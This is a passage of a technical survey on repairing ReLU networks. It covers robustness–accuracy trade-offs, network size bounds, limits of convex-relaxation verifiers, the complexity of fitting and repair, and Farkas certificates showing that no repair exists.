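In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) argue that accuracy and robustness can conflict however much data there is. They construct a classification task with two labels, +1 and −1. One feature equals the label with probability p, say 0.95, and the opposite label otherwise. Each of d further features is the label times a small number η, plus random noise with variance 1. Each of these alone predicts the label only slightly better than chance, but their average predicts it with more than 99% accuracy once η is at least 3/√d.

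The attacker may change each feature by up to 2η, which is enough to shift all the weak features from one label's pattern to the other's. Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with accuracy 1 − δ has accuracy at most δp/(1 − p) under attack. With p = 0.95, a classifier that is 99% accurate without an attack is at most 19% accurate under attack, and one that is 96% accurate without an attack is at most 76% accurate under attack.

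The factor p/(1 − p) comes from inputs whose strong feature points to +1 while their weak features look like −1. Under attack, most of these inputs have the true label +1, so a robust classifier should output +1. Without an attack, they arise only when the true label is −1 and the strong feature is wrong, so outputting +1 is a mistake. Such inputs with label +1 under attack are p/(1 − p) times as common as such inputs without an attack, so giving up one percentage point of accuracy without attack can raise robust accuracy by up to 19 points when p = 0.95.

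Yang and colleagues reply that this task is not r-separated, because this kind of noise has no upper limit and the two classes overlap. The attack is also as large as the distance between the class averages of the weak features, whereas the usual attacks on images are much smaller than the separation between classes. They conclude that the trade-off seen in image classification isn't intrinsic. Tsipras and colleagues, who made the original claim, wrote in their ICLR abstract that an inherent tension "exists" and in a later version that it "may exist".

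Both theorems are correct, and they apply to different data. *Limitations of Adversarial Robustness* (2018) extends the result of Tsipras and colleagues to a wider family of distributions, though its theorem also requires conditions on how the data is spread. When the classes are instead separated, a classifier can be both robust and accurate, but it can be hard to learn. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) gives an example in which exactly one straight boundary is perfectly robust while many are perfectly accurate. To find the robust one, a learner needs examples close to the edges of both classes, and the number of examples it needs grows with the dimension.

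Yang and colleagues' experiments fit this reading. On CIFAR-10, a network they trained against attacks classified about 93% of the attacked training images correctly but only 44% of the attacked test images. Its accuracy on ordinary test images was 84%, compared with 94% for a normally trained network. So the network had the capacity to fit the training images robustly but failed to generalise. Yang and colleagues add that curated benchmarks may give a false sense of security, since real tasks are messier.

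For repair, the existence question matters more. The trade-off theorem can't show that a repair problem with finitely many data points is impossible, even if the points come from the task that Tsipras and colleagues constructed. With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, the attack radius is 0.06. The balls around two random points overlap only if the points agree to within 0.12 in every feature, which practically never happens. Some function is therefore robust and correct on the training set, though the theorem guarantees that it does badly on new data.

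### From a consistent specification to a network

By the universal approximation theorem, for any continuous function on a closed and bounded region and any tolerance, some ReLU network stays within that tolerance of the function everywhere on the region. So if a continuous function satisfies every property with some slack, meaning that the satisfaction function is at least some positive number throughout each region, a network close enough to that function satisfies every property too. The theorem gives no useful limit on the network's size.

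The slack is unnecessary when the allowed sets are convex, meaning they contain the straight line between any two of their points, and the specification has finitely many regions, each closed, bounded and flat-sided. We can then cut the input space into triangles, or their higher-dimensional equivalents, so that each region consists of whole pieces. At each corner, we choose an output allowed by every region containing that corner, and we interpolate linearly inside each piece. A piece inside a region has all its corners in that region, so their outputs lie in the allowed set, and by convexity so do the interpolated outputs.

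The resulting function is continuous and made of finitely many flat pieces. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller et al., 2023) cites a result that ReLU networks can represent every such function exactly, and that ⌈log₂(d + 1)⌉ layers are always enough for d inputs, which is three layers for the five inputs of ACAS Xu. Under these conditions, the overlap test is therefore complete. Either some group of regions shares an input at which their allowed sets have no common point, or some ReLU network satisfies the whole specification.

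If the sets of allowed outputs are not convex, the test can miss a contradiction. For example, a specification might require f(0) = 0, f(1) = 1, and f(x) equal to either 0 or 1 for every x in [0, 1]. Each input has an allowed output, but no continuous function meets all three requirements. Several ACAS Xu properties also have nonconvex output sets, such as φ8, which requires either weak left or clear of conflict to score lowest. Replacing such a set with a convex subset, such as "weak left scores lowest", is still safe. If the stricter specification passes the test, so does the original. If it fails, the original may still have a solution.

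### Counting the bends of a network

A network with a fixed architecture may be unable to satisfy a specification even if the specification is consistent. A network with one hidden ReLU neuron can't solve the running example, in which f must go up and come back down, because with weights of any size its output either never falls or never rises as x grows. The network computes f(x) = c + v·ReLU(wx + b). As x grows, wx + b either never falls or never rises, depending on the sign of w. ReLU preserves this, multiplying by v can only swap the two cases, and adding c changes neither.

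In a network with one hidden layer of m neurons, each neuron bends at most once, at the x where its weighted sum is zero. The output is a sum of these neurons, so it has at most m bends and m + 1 straight pieces. Suppose the specification requires the output to switch between low and high T times as x increases (low, high, low is T = 2). Each rise needs a piece with positive slope and each fall needs one with negative slope, so the output needs at least T pieces and the network needs at least T − 1 hidden neurons.

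For the running example the bound gives one neuron, but the monotonicity proof shows that one is too few. The count misses the fact that one of a single neuron's two pieces is always flat. Two neurons also fall short of the bound, since they can't produce low, high, low, high:

- If both neurons are active on the same side of their bends, one outer piece is flat.
- If the left neuron is active to its left and the right neuron to its right, the middle piece is flat.
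- If each is active on the side facing the other, the middle slope is the sum of the outer slopes, so it can't have the opposite sign to both.

The bound is exact for three neurons. The function 5 − 2ReLU(x − 1) + 2ReLU(2 − x) − 3ReLU(3 − x) takes the values 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 at x = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 3.5, so it alternates four times.

The counting argument works in any number of dimensions because each first-layer neuron bends at most once along a straight line through the input space. If the requirements alternate T times along some line, they are architecture-infeasible for every network with a single hidden layer of fewer than T − 1 neurons. The proof consists of T + 1 points and is easy to check. A network with T − 1 or more hidden neurons may still be too small.

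Depth makes the counting argument much weaker. Each layer can split every existing piece into at most one more part than it has neurons, so the limit along a line is the product of (width + 1) over the hidden layers. The tent 2ReLU(x) − 4ReLU(x − 0.5) maps [0, 1] onto itself, and applying it ten times gives 1,024 pieces from 20 neurons, where a single hidden layer would need at least 1,023. An ACAS Xu network has six hidden layers of 50 neurons, so its limit along a line is 51⁶, about 18 billion pieces. No plausible specification alternates that often, so counting pieces can't prove a repair of these networks impossible.

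### How many parameters robust fitting takes

Other lower bounds apply to the number of parameters (weights) a network needs to fit n data points robustly. The best known is the law of robustness, which Bubeck and Sellke (2021) prove in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*. They measure robustness by the Lipschitz constant, the most the output can change per unit of distance between inputs, so a smaller constant means a more robust network.

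Their theorem has three assumptions:

- The output changes smoothly with the p parameters, and the size of the parameters is at most polynomial in n and the input dimension d.
- The inputs come from a distribution with a property called isoperimetry, or from a mixture of such distributions. Under isoperimetry, a function with a small Lipschitz constant is close to its average almost everywhere. Uniform points on a high-dimensional sphere are an example.
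- The labels contain noise, with an average variance σ² above zero.

Then, with high probability over the data, every function in the family with a mean squared training error of at most σ² − e satisfies

Lip(f) ≥ roughly (e/σ) · √(nd/p),

where "roughly" hides constants and logarithms. With p of order n, about as many parameters as data points, the Lipschitz constant must grow like √d. To keep it bounded, a network needs about nd parameters.

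The proof is essentially a counting argument. Fix one function with Lipschitz constant L and give the data random labels of +1 and −1. By isoperimetry, the function can't be near +1 on a large share of inputs and near −1 on another large share, so the chance that it fits all n points is at most about exp(−nd/L²). A family with p parameters behaves like about eᵖ functions, so the chance that any of them fits is at most about exp(p − nd/L²). This is tiny unless p is at least about nd/L², or equivalently, L is at least about √(nd/p).

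Bubeck and Sellke also show that the law can't be improved much, since n(d + 1) parameters are enough to fit well-spread points with a bounded Lipschitz constant. They compare the law with real data, though they call this discussion highly speculative. For MNIST, with 60,000 images and a guessed effective dimension between 15 and 150, the law requires 10⁶ to 10⁷ parameters. In other researchers' experiments, networks reached good robust accuracy somewhere between 2 × 10⁵ and 3 × 10⁶ parameters. For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke estimate 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹, while the networks trained robustly on it had 10⁸ to 10⁹.

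The law describes typical random data, and its formula leaves the constants open, so it can't determine whether a repair problem with one fixed data set is feasible. The Lipschitz requirement by itself has an exact test, which is to compare L with the slope between every pair of data points, |yᵢ − yⱼ| divided by the distance between xᵢ and xⱼ. If any slope exceeds L, no function with Lipschitz constant L fits the data. If none does, the function that takes the smallest value of yᵢ + L·(distance from x to xᵢ) over all i fits every point and has Lipschitz constant at most L. The test doesn't show whether a given architecture can represent such a function.

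According to *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022), the law's factor d depends on isoperimetry, because a number of parameters of order n may be enough on general distributions. The paper also shows that when the amount of data is more than exponential in d, no bounded Lipschitz constant is possible for any distribution on a bounded region, so extra parameters don't help. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) starts from the general bound for such data, under which the Lipschitz constant is at least of order n^(1/d). A rough reason is that among n points in a box of side 1, some are only about n^(−1/d) apart, and noise gives these neighbours different labels. For d = 5 and n = 100,000, the bound is a slope of about 10. The paper extends the analysis to the loss under attack and obtains the same order for all Lipschitz functions together. For only those functions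 with a small error, the bound also depends on the size of the attack.

Kim and colleagues ask how many parameters a network needs to output the right label throughout a ball around each of N points. Their answer depends on ρ, the radius of the balls divided by s, half the smallest distance between differently labelled points. A network size P that works for every data set of N points in d dimensions must satisfy

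P ≥ of order (ρ²·min{N, d} + 1)·d + min{1/√(1 − ρ²), √d}·√N.

The √N part holds even without requiring robustness. A network family that can produce every labelling of N points needs at least about √N parameters, by a classical argument about how many labellings p parameters can produce. This already gives a bound that is exponential in the dimension, because a cube in d dimensions has 2ᵈ corners, so some labelling of the corners needs at least about 2^(d/2) parameters. Other labellings are easy. For example, a constant network is enough if all the corners have the same label.

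The sizes that Kim and colleagues prove sufficient, leaving out logarithms and a term of order d, are these:

| Robustness ratio ρ | Parameters that suffice for any data set |
| --- | --- |
| up to 1/(5N√d) | √N |
| 1/(5N√d) to 1/(5√d) | N·d^(1/4)·ρ^(1/2), with an arbitrarily small error |
| 1/(5√d) to 1 | N·d²·ρ⁴ |

For very small balls, robustness requires no extra parameters. For larger balls, the lower and upper bounds on the number of parameters needed are far apart. With N = 10,000, d = 100 and ρ = 0.5, they are about 2,700 and 6 million, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. If a network's parameter count falls between the bounds, they don't settle whether any weights can satisfy the specification.

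One step of the lower-bound proof is explicit enough to decide a specific example. Suppose the origin has label 2 and the d unit vectors (1, 0, …, 0), (0, 1, 0, …, 0) and so on have label 1. Points with different labels are 1 apart, so s is 1/2 and the balls have radius ρ/2. Let W be the weight matrix of the first hidden layer, which has m neurons.

1. If an input near the origin and an input near a unit vector give the same weighted sums, every later layer gets the same values and the outputs are equal. So no difference between two such inputs may be a vector that W sends to zero.
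2. The differences fill a ball of radius ρ around each unit vector, so every unit vector must be at least ρ away from the space that W sends to zero.
3. The squared distances from the d unit vectors to that space add up to at most m, so the smallest is at most m/d.

Hence ρ² ≤ m/d, and the first layer needs at least ρ²d neurons. With d = 784, the number of pixels in an MNIST image, and ρ = 0.9, the minimum is 636 neurons, whatever the size of the later layers. Similarly, if the first layer is frozen and gives equal weighted sums for two inputs from regions where the specification requires incompatible outputs, no change to the later layers can repair the network.

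For other data sets the width bound is only a worst case. Kim and colleagues show that when distance is the largest change in any pixel, some data sets need a first layer as wide as min{N − 1, d} for every ρ above 1/2. The cleaned SVHN data has a ρ of about 0.66 at the usual attack radius, and its images have 3,072 values each. SVHN may still need fewer than 3,072 neurons in the first layer, since its images may be arranged more conveniently than those in the proof.

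*Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth* (2026) gives the newest bounds for fitting points without robustness. Robust fitting needs at least as large a network. The √N figure depends on how close together the points are. When the smallest distance δ between points shrinks no faster than a power of 1/N, about √N parameters suffice in a fixed dimension. If δ can be exponentially small in N, a network of width W and depth L needs W²L to be at least of order N, even with only two labels. These bounds again concern the hardest data sets, but the dependence on distance is relevant to repair because counterexamples often lie very close to data on which the network must keep its outputs.

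### What a verifier can prove about a network

A repair method that accepts only weights its verifier can prove safe will reject a correct network that the verifier cannot prove safe. Many fast verifiers use convex relaxation, which replaces the exact behaviour of the ReLUs with a larger convex set that is easier to calculate with. The resulting bounds are valid but may be loose. Interval arithmetic is the crudest version, and the triangle relaxation is the tightest that treats each neuron separately. If a neuron's weighted sum v lies between l < 0 and u > 0, the triangle relaxation requires the output to be at least 0, at least v, and at most u(v − l)/(u − l).

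The tent function has a true minimum of 1 on [0.45, 0.55]. Interval arithmetic gave a lower bound of 0.78, while the triangle relaxation gives exactly 1. The first neuron outputs x. For the second neuron, v = x − 0.5 lies between −0.05 and 0.05, so the relaxation bounds its output above by (x − 0.45)/2. The tent is therefore at least 20/9 × (x − (x − 0.45)) = 20/9 × 0.45 = 1.

Baader and colleagues ask which functions can be represented by a ReLU network on which such bounds are exact for every box of inputs. For functions of one input, such a network exists under interval arithmetic if the function only rises or only falls, and an earlier result rules one out if the function has a turning point, as |x| does. Under the triangle relaxation, such networks also exist for convex functions and, by symmetry, for concave ones such as the tent on [0, 1]. Under multi-neuron relaxations, which treat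 several neurons of a layer jointly, they exist for every piecewise linear function of one input and need only a single hidden layer.

With two inputs, even the triangle relaxation cannot give exact bounds for max(x, y). The natural network is y + ReLU(x − y). On the unit square, x − y lies between −1 and 1, so the relaxation allows y + (x − y + 1)/2, which reaches 1.5 at the corner (1, 1), while the true maximum is 1. Baader and colleagues prove that every other finite ReLU network for this function also has inexact bounds on some box. They work in a small region around a point with x = y, where neurons bend only along that line. In this region, they can replace the whole network with one of the form b + ax + cy + α·ReLU(x − y) without making the bounds any looser, and the calculation above rules out exact bounds for that form.

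This theorem concerns exact bounds, but a repair only needs bounds tight enough to prove the property. Baader and colleagues cite an earlier theorem that, for every continuous function on a bounded region and every tolerance, some ReLU network has interval bounds within that tolerance of the true ones on every box. So if some continuous function satisfies a specification with slack, interval arithmetic can certify some network for it, though that network may be huge. The steeper tent with k = 3 was provable earlier because it had slack. The limits of a relaxation therefore don't prove that a concrete repair problem has no certifiable solution, unless the architecture is fixed and someone has checked every possible setting of its weights.

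*Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) proves that treating neurons jointly doesn't remove the limit. Its example has two inputs in [−1, 1] and a first layer that outputs u₁ = ReLU(−x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5) and u₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5). The rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|. The first layer can reach (2, 0) and (0, 2) but not their midpoint (1, 1), and the true minimum of the output is 1. Any convex set containing both reachable points also contains the midpoint, where the output is 0. So no convex relaxation that works layer by layer can prove a lower bound above 0.

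Scaling up the last layer makes the error arbitrarily large. Relaxations that cover several layers at once fail in the same way if they cover at most a fixed fraction of the network, below 100%, because extra layers that copy their inputs can separate the two halves of the example so far that no group of layers includes both. Mao and colleagues checked their proofs in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments.

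The result applies to relaxations used on their own. Splitting the input region into small enough convex parts makes multi-neuron bounds exact, and complete verifiers already split a problem into cases. In the comparison by Mao and colleagues, the strongest layerwise relaxation never needs more parts than a method that treats neurons one at a time, and sometimes needs exponentially fewer.

Rewriting the network also restores exact bounds. For any ReLU network and any fixed convex, flat-sided input region, Mao and colleagues construct a second network that computes the same function on the region and has exact multi-neuron bounds there. They add neurons at the end that clip the output to its true minimum and maximum over that region, which removes the excess introduced by the relaxation.

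Mao and colleagues contrast this with the impossibility result for max(x, y), but that result, by Baader and colleagues, requires exact bounds on every box, while the rewriting is for one region chosen in advance. For one region, clipping can help even interval arithmetic. The network 1 − ReLU(1 − y − ReLU(x − y)) equals max(x, y) on the unit square, and interval arithmetic gives it the exact range [0, 1] there, compared with [0, 2] for the unclipped network. On the smaller square [0.4, 0.6]², the clipping has no effect, and interval arithmetic gives [0.4, 0.8] instead of the exact range [0.4, 0.6].

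Mao and colleagues say that their construction is not practical because it uses the exact bounds that the verifier is supposed to find. Clipping the output to the required range instead of the true one doesn't need those bounds. But if the network breaks the requirement, the clipping changes its outputs, which amounts to repairing the network through its architecture.

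## How hard it is to decide whether suitable weights exist

The overlap test and the counting bounds settle some repair problems without a search. In the others, the requirements are consistent and no bound rules out the architecture, so someone has to find suitable weights or prove that none exist. Complexity theory describes how the worst-case computation for this search grows with the size of the problem. For neural networks, that growth depends mostly on whether the inputs, the weights or both are unknown.

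### The classes and the questions they model

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps is at most a fixed power of the length of the problem's description. Linear programming has such algorithms. Harder problems fall into classes, each of which models a type of question:

- NP: is there a short object that passes a quick check? For example, does some assignment of true and false make a given logical formula true? Every "yes" has a short proof, namely the assignment. In the mirror class coNP, every "no" has one.
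- The second level of the polynomial hierarchy, written Σ₂ᵖ: is there a choice that works against every response, such as an opening move that wins whatever the opponent does? Even someone who knows the right choice still has to check it against all responses.
- The existential theory of the reals, written ∃ℝ: do some real numbers satisfy a given system of polynomial equations and inequalities? For xy = 1 and x + y = 3 they do, but x is (3 ± √5)/2, which has infinitely many digits.
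- ∃∀ℝ: are there real numbers for which a polynomial condition holds whatever values some other real numbers take?

A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every problem in the class reduces to it in polynomial time. Schaefer, Cardinal and Miltzow (2024), in *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class*, explain that ∃ℝ contains NP and lies within PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Most researchers expect ∃ℝ to be strictly larger than NP, but nobody has proved it. The relation between ∃ℝ and the polynomial hierarchy is also open.

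| Question about a ReLU network | Known | Unknown | Class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does some input break the property? | weights | input | NP-complete |
| Do some weights fit the data? | data | real weights | ∃ℝ-complete |
| Do some weights of limited length fit the data? | data | rational weights | NP-complete |
| Do some weights on a grid make every input safe? | input region | grid weights, then inputs | in Σ₂ᵖ |
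| Do some real weights make every input safe? | input region | real weights, then inputs | in ∃∀ℝ |

### Verification: known weights, unknown input

Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether some input in a given region leads to an output in a given set, even for networks with a single hidden layer and one output. A list of which neurons are active serves as a short proof of a "yes". The list determines whether each ReLU passes its value on or outputs zero, so the network becomes a linear function, and a linear program can check whether a suitable input exists. Katz and colleagues had claimed the same result in *Reluplex*, but they used the input itself as the proof and did not bound how many digits it needs.

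The tent function from the first section has only two activation patterns on [0.45, 0.55], one on each side of 0.5. A network with n ReLUs can have up to 2ⁿ patterns, so trying them all can take exponential time. If the number of ReLUs is bounded by a constant, the number of patterns is also bounded, and the problem can be solved in polynomial time.

A counterexample is a short proof that a network is unsafe, but in general there is no comparably short proof that a network is safe. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (2023) shows that attacking a ReLU classifier is NP-complete and proving it robust around an input is coNP-complete.

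### Fitting: known inputs, unknown weights

Abrahamsen, Kleist and Miltzow (2021) prove in *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete* that it is ∃ℝ-complete to decide whether a network has weights and biases whose total error on given data is at most a threshold. This holds even for one hidden layer, three outputs, data consisting of zeros and ones, and a threshold of zero. Every neuron in their construction outputs its weighted sum without a ReLU. The hardness comes from the pattern of connections, which they chose to make training difficult, and a fully connected network of this kind would be easy to train.

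Bertschinger, Hertrich and colleagues (2022) prove in *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-Complete* that the problem is ∃ℝ-complete even without special wiring. Their result covers exact fitting by fully connected networks with two inputs, one hidden layer of ReLUs and two outputs. The number of data points in their construction is proportional to the number of hidden neurons, and the points have only 13 different labels. With one output instead of two, the problem is NP-complete. If there are more hidden neurons than data points, an exact fit always exists, provided no input appears with two different labels.

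Fitting is a special case of counterexample removal with hard accuracy constraints, because each data point acts as a property on a single input. Removal is therefore at least as hard as fitting when all weights are free. The proof that an infeasible removal problem appears after finitely many counterexamples assumed an exact removal step, which requires solving an ∃ℝ-hard problem in every round. Bertschinger and colleagues note that ∃ℝ-complete problems have no equivalent of the highly optimised general-purpose solvers that exist for NP-complete problems. The known exact methods take time at least exponential in the number of unknowns.

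### Products of unknowns

An active hidden neuron contributes v·(wx + b) = vwx + vb to the output. In verification, v, w and b are known numbers, so this expression is linear in the unknown x. In fitting, x is known, but the unknown v multiplies the unknowns w and b. In a deeper network, weights from more layers multiply each other. Such products can force a weight to be irrational. For example, if a network uses one weight a on two successive connections, it computes f(x) = a·a·x, and requiring f(1) = 2 forces a to be √2 or −√2.

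*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* isolates this cause by using networks without ReLUs. Verifying such a network is a linear program when the weights are known. If each weight may vary within a small interval, deciding whether some weights and some input produce a forbidden output is ∃ℝ-complete, even if the intervals shrink as the network grows. The proof encodes equations of the forms p + q = r and pq = 1, which are enough to express any polynomial system. A connection with weight p from an input fixed at 1 produces the value p, a following connection with weight q produces pq, and an output requirement sets pq to 1. So if the weights in a verifier's encoding of a network are made unknowns, the same solver can no longer handle the problem.

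The products also explain the jump between one output and two. If a hidden ReLU neuron feeds a single output, its outgoing weight v can move inside the ReLU:

v·ReLU(wx + b) = ±ReLU(|v|wx + |v|b).

With one output, moving |v| inside the neuron's activation function leaves only the sign of v outside. For a given choice of signs and activation patterns, the output at each data point is then linear in the remaining unknowns. With two outputs, the neuron has outgoing weights v₁ and v₂, and moving |v₁| inside leaves the ratio v₂/v₁ outside, where it still multiplies unknowns.

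### Repair: some weights for every input

Repair combines the two searches. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* classifies the version from the first section, in which at most k weights may change. If the new weights must lie on a finite grid, they can be written down and checking them is a verification problem in coNP, so the repair problem is in Σ₂ᵖ. If the weights may be any real numbers that satisfy given linear inequalities, the problem is in ∃∀ℝ, one quantifier above ∃ℝ.

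Both results are upper bounds. The paper conjectures, but does not prove, that the problems are complete for these classes. Its version of repair has no accuracy requirement. Adding hard accuracy constraints makes repair with free real weights ∃ℝ-hard, because the problem then includes fitting a network to data.

Related problems with the same structure provide some evidence for the conjecture. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* proves that detecting a backdoor trigger is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. A trigger here is a patch of values from a finite list that forces every input carrying it into one class. In *The Complexity of ReLU Network Synthesis from a Parameter Multiset*, Myrisiotis (2026) studies whether a network can be built from a given collection of numbers, using each number at most once as a weight or bias. The number of neurons is limited, but the wiring can be chosen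 freely. Deciding whether such a network can match even two labelled examples is NP-complete. Deciding whether one with four neurons can match a Boolean circuit on all inputs of zeros and ones is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Deciding whether one can stay within 1 of a given ReLU network throughout the unit cube is also Σ₂ᵖ-complete, even with a single neuron that has no ReLU.

However, a requirement on all inputs does not always push a problem to the second level. Myrisiotis shows that when a new network must match a target ReLU network on every real input, and the limit on neurons is fixed, polynomially many test inputs distinguish all candidates that compute different functions. The problem then reduces to one condition in NP and one in coNP. Myrisiotis discloses that the AI tools Codex and Claude Code found almost all of the proofs. Neither these results nor the one on triggers settles how hard repair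 is when the wiring is given and the weights can take any value in the allowed set.

If grid repair is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, the repair loop must take more than polynomially many rounds on some inputs, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, which complexity theorists consider unlikely. On a grid, a solver for NP problems can do both the verification and the removal step in each round. If the loop always finished after polynomially many rounds, grid repair would therefore fall below the second level of the hierarchy, and the hierarchy would collapse.

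### Rounding the weights

A repair problem can have a solution in real numbers but none on a grid of rational values. Bertschinger and colleagues prove that for every algebraic number (a root of a polynomial with integer coefficients), some fitting problem with rational data has an exact solution only if the weights can use that number. The problem for √2 therefore has no exact solution on any rational grid, however fine. Grid weights are also real numbers, so a proof that no suitable real weights exist covers every grid. A proof for one grid doesn't rule out a solution on a finer one.

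Allowing some tolerance in the output usually removes the difficulty. In the example f(x) = a·a·x, suppose f(1) may lie anywhere in [1.999, 2.001]. No weight with two decimals works, since 1.41² is 1.9881 and 1.42² is 2.0164, but 1.414 works, since its square is about 1.9994. More generally, if some real weights satisfy all requirements with slack on a closed and bounded input region, then by continuity every sufficiently fine grid that covers the neighbourhood of those weights contains a solution.

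Rounding each weight to its nearest grid value may still miss that solution. Rounding the tent's weights to three decimals breaks its specification, as the first section showed, even though 2.223 and −4.446 are on the same grid and satisfy it. A tool that searches over real weights and rounds at the end must therefore verify the rounded network, and if verification fails, the grid may still contain a repair. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* recommends that a repair tool state whether it solves the grid problem or the continuous one.

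Limited precision also lowers the complexity of fitting. *Why ReLU?* (Doron-Arad and Mossel, 2026) requires the weights to be rational numbers whose total length is at most polynomial in the size of the problem. Fitting is then NP-complete for piecewise-linear activations such as ReLU, at any depth, because a computer can evaluate the network at the proposed weights in polynomial time. With polynomial activations of degree two or more, the numbers inside a deep network can become exponentially long, and the problem is much harder.

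### Short proofs of infeasibility and easy special cases

Fitting with one output is NP-complete, so no method is likely to produce a short infeasibility certificate for every fitting, removal or repair problem. If every infeasible case of an NP-complete problem had a short proof that a computer could check quickly, NP would equal coNP, which is considered unlikely. Every infeasible fitting problem has a finite certificate, because exact procedures can decide fitting, but some certificates may be exponentially long.

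The problem is easier when only the last layer's weights can change. The frozen layers produce known numbers for a given input, so the output is linear in the unknown weights. If linear inequalities describe the allowed outputs, finding weights that remove a finite list of counterexamples is a linear program, which has a short proof of infeasibility when no such weights exist.

If no last-layer weights satisfy the specification, a short proof of this exists even for the whole input region, as long as the allowed output sets are closed and convex and the weights are bounded. For each input, the last-layer weights that handle it correctly form a closed, bounded, convex set. Helly's theorem says that if such sets in n dimensions have no common point, then some n + 1 of them have none. The last layer of an ACAS Xu network has 50 × 5 weights and 5 biases, or 255 numbers, so at most 256 inputs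 are enough to prove that no last layer works. Finding those inputs can be as hard as verification.

If the repair changes the weights of one earlier layer instead, the constraints still contain no products of unknown weights, but which later neurons are active now depends on the unknowns. For a finite list of counterexamples, the problem is in NP, because a solver can guess which neurons are active on each counterexample and then solve a linear program.

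In *New Complexity-Theoretic Frontiers of Tractability for Neural Network Training*, Brand, Ganian and Rocton (2026) extend the easy cases to networks of any fixed size in which each hidden neuron feeds at most one other neuron. Their algorithm trains such networks, including ones with several outputs and hidden layers, to the exact optimum in polynomial time, although the degree of the polynomial grows with the network. It is an open question whether the same is possible for every ReLU network of fixed size.

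They also show how to replace any fixed-size architecture with one that is at least as expressive and that their algorithm can train. One way is to give each neuron a separate copy for every path to an output. Training the enlarged network is an easier problem, and if no weights let it fit the data, none will let the original fit it either. This works only for very small networks. In an ACAS Xu network, every neuron in the first hidden layer would need 50⁵ × 5 copies, about 1.6 billion.

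### What worst-case hardness leaves open

A completeness theorem implies that some cases are hard, under the usual assumptions about complexity classes. It doesn't give a running time for a particular network or show how common the hard cases are. Abrahamsen and colleagues call their result only an indication of practical difficulty, because they chose the architecture, required an exact optimum and assumed exact arithmetic. They don't know whether getting within a small error of the optimum is also hard.

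The art gallery problem, which asks how few guards can see every point of a floor plan, is also ∃ℝ-complete, yet specialised heuristics solve it well in practice. Bertschinger and colleagues use this example to show that good heuristics for training remain possible. A heuristic can prove that suitable weights exist by finding them, but if it finds none, they may still exist.

Verification can stay hard even when the weights are not chosen exactly. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* describes a result by Soltanalian in which random noise shifts every weight and bias before verification starts. Unless fast randomised algorithms exist for all of NP, no verifier that is always correct and always gives an answer can run in polynomial time on average over this noise. The noise is added to known weights, so the result does not cover the search for new weights.

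## Infeasibility certificates from solvers

When the linear program for repairing only the last layer has no solution, solvers can return a short proof that none exists. Repair methods for other layers must restrict the problem to get a linear program, so a proof of infeasibility applies only to the restricted problem, and the original may still have a solution.

### Farkas' lemma

Write a system of linear inequalities as Av ≤ b, where v lists the unknowns and each row is one inequality. Farkas' lemma states that the system has no solution exactly when there are multipliers λ, one per inequality and none of them negative, with

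λᵀA = 0 and λᵀb < 0.

Multiplying each inequality by its multiplier and adding the results cancels all the unknowns and leaves a false statement such as 0 ≤ −1. Any solution would also have to satisfy the sum, so such multipliers rule out a solution. The lemma also states that every system without a solution has such multipliers, which is harder to prove.

In the running example, the hidden neurons are frozen at ReLU(x) and ReLU(x + 1). On [0, 1] the network computes f(x) = v₁x + v₂(x + 1) + c, and the repair can adjust v₁, v₂ and c.

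| Requirement | As an inequality in the unknowns | Multiplier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| f(0) ≤ 0.1 | v₂ + c ≤ 0.1 | 1/2 |
| f(1) ≤ 0.1 | v₁ + 2v₂ + c ≤ 0.1 | 1/2 |
| f(0.5) ≥ 1 | −0.5v₁ − 1.5v₂ − c ≤ −1 | 1 |
| Sum | 0 ≤ −0.9 | |

The three multipliers are an infeasibility certificate. Anyone can check it without trusting the solver by computing the frozen neurons' outputs at three inputs and doing the addition. The certificate uses the safety property only at x = 0.5, but it proves infeasibility for the whole region [0.45, 0.55].

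The proof works because the frozen layer maps the inputs 0, 0.5 and 1 to the vectors (0, 1), (0.5, 1.5) and (1, 2), and the second vector is the midpoint of the other two. Any last layer's output for the second must therefore be the average of its outputs for the other two. Similarly, in a two-class classifier, a last layer can separate a finite set of points exactly when no weighted average of one class's hidden vectors equals a weighted average of the other's. If two such averages are equal, their weights are the Farkas multipliers.

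Gokavarapu (2025), in *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification*, uses the same kind of certificate for verification. In that setting, the network's weights are known, the unknowns are the input and the neurons' values, and a certificate proves that no counterexample exists. Gokavarapu requires certificates to consist of rational numbers so that a simple program can check the conditions on λ exactly.

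Most solvers round, which can invalidate a certificate. If the first multiplier above came out as 0.499, the sum would be −0.001(v₂ + c) ≤ −0.9001, which is not a contradiction because it holds whenever v₂ + c is at least 900.1. It still rules out all weights of absolute value up to 450, so a slightly wrong certificate can still prove infeasibility when the weights are capped.

Certificates are also small. With n unknowns, n + 1 inequalities with nonzero multipliers are always enough, however many the linear program contains.

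### The decoupled network

Changing a weight in an earlier layer alters both the values that neurons pass on and which neurons are active, so the problem is no longer a linear program.

*Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) separates the two effects by giving the network two copies of its weights. The first copy, the activation channel, runs as an ordinary network and is used only to determine which neurons are active. The second copy, the value channel, computes the output. A value neuron outputs its weighted sum, even a negative one, if its counterpart in the activation channel is active, and zero otherwise. As long as the two copies are identical, the decoupled network computes the same function as the original. Repair changes only the value channel.

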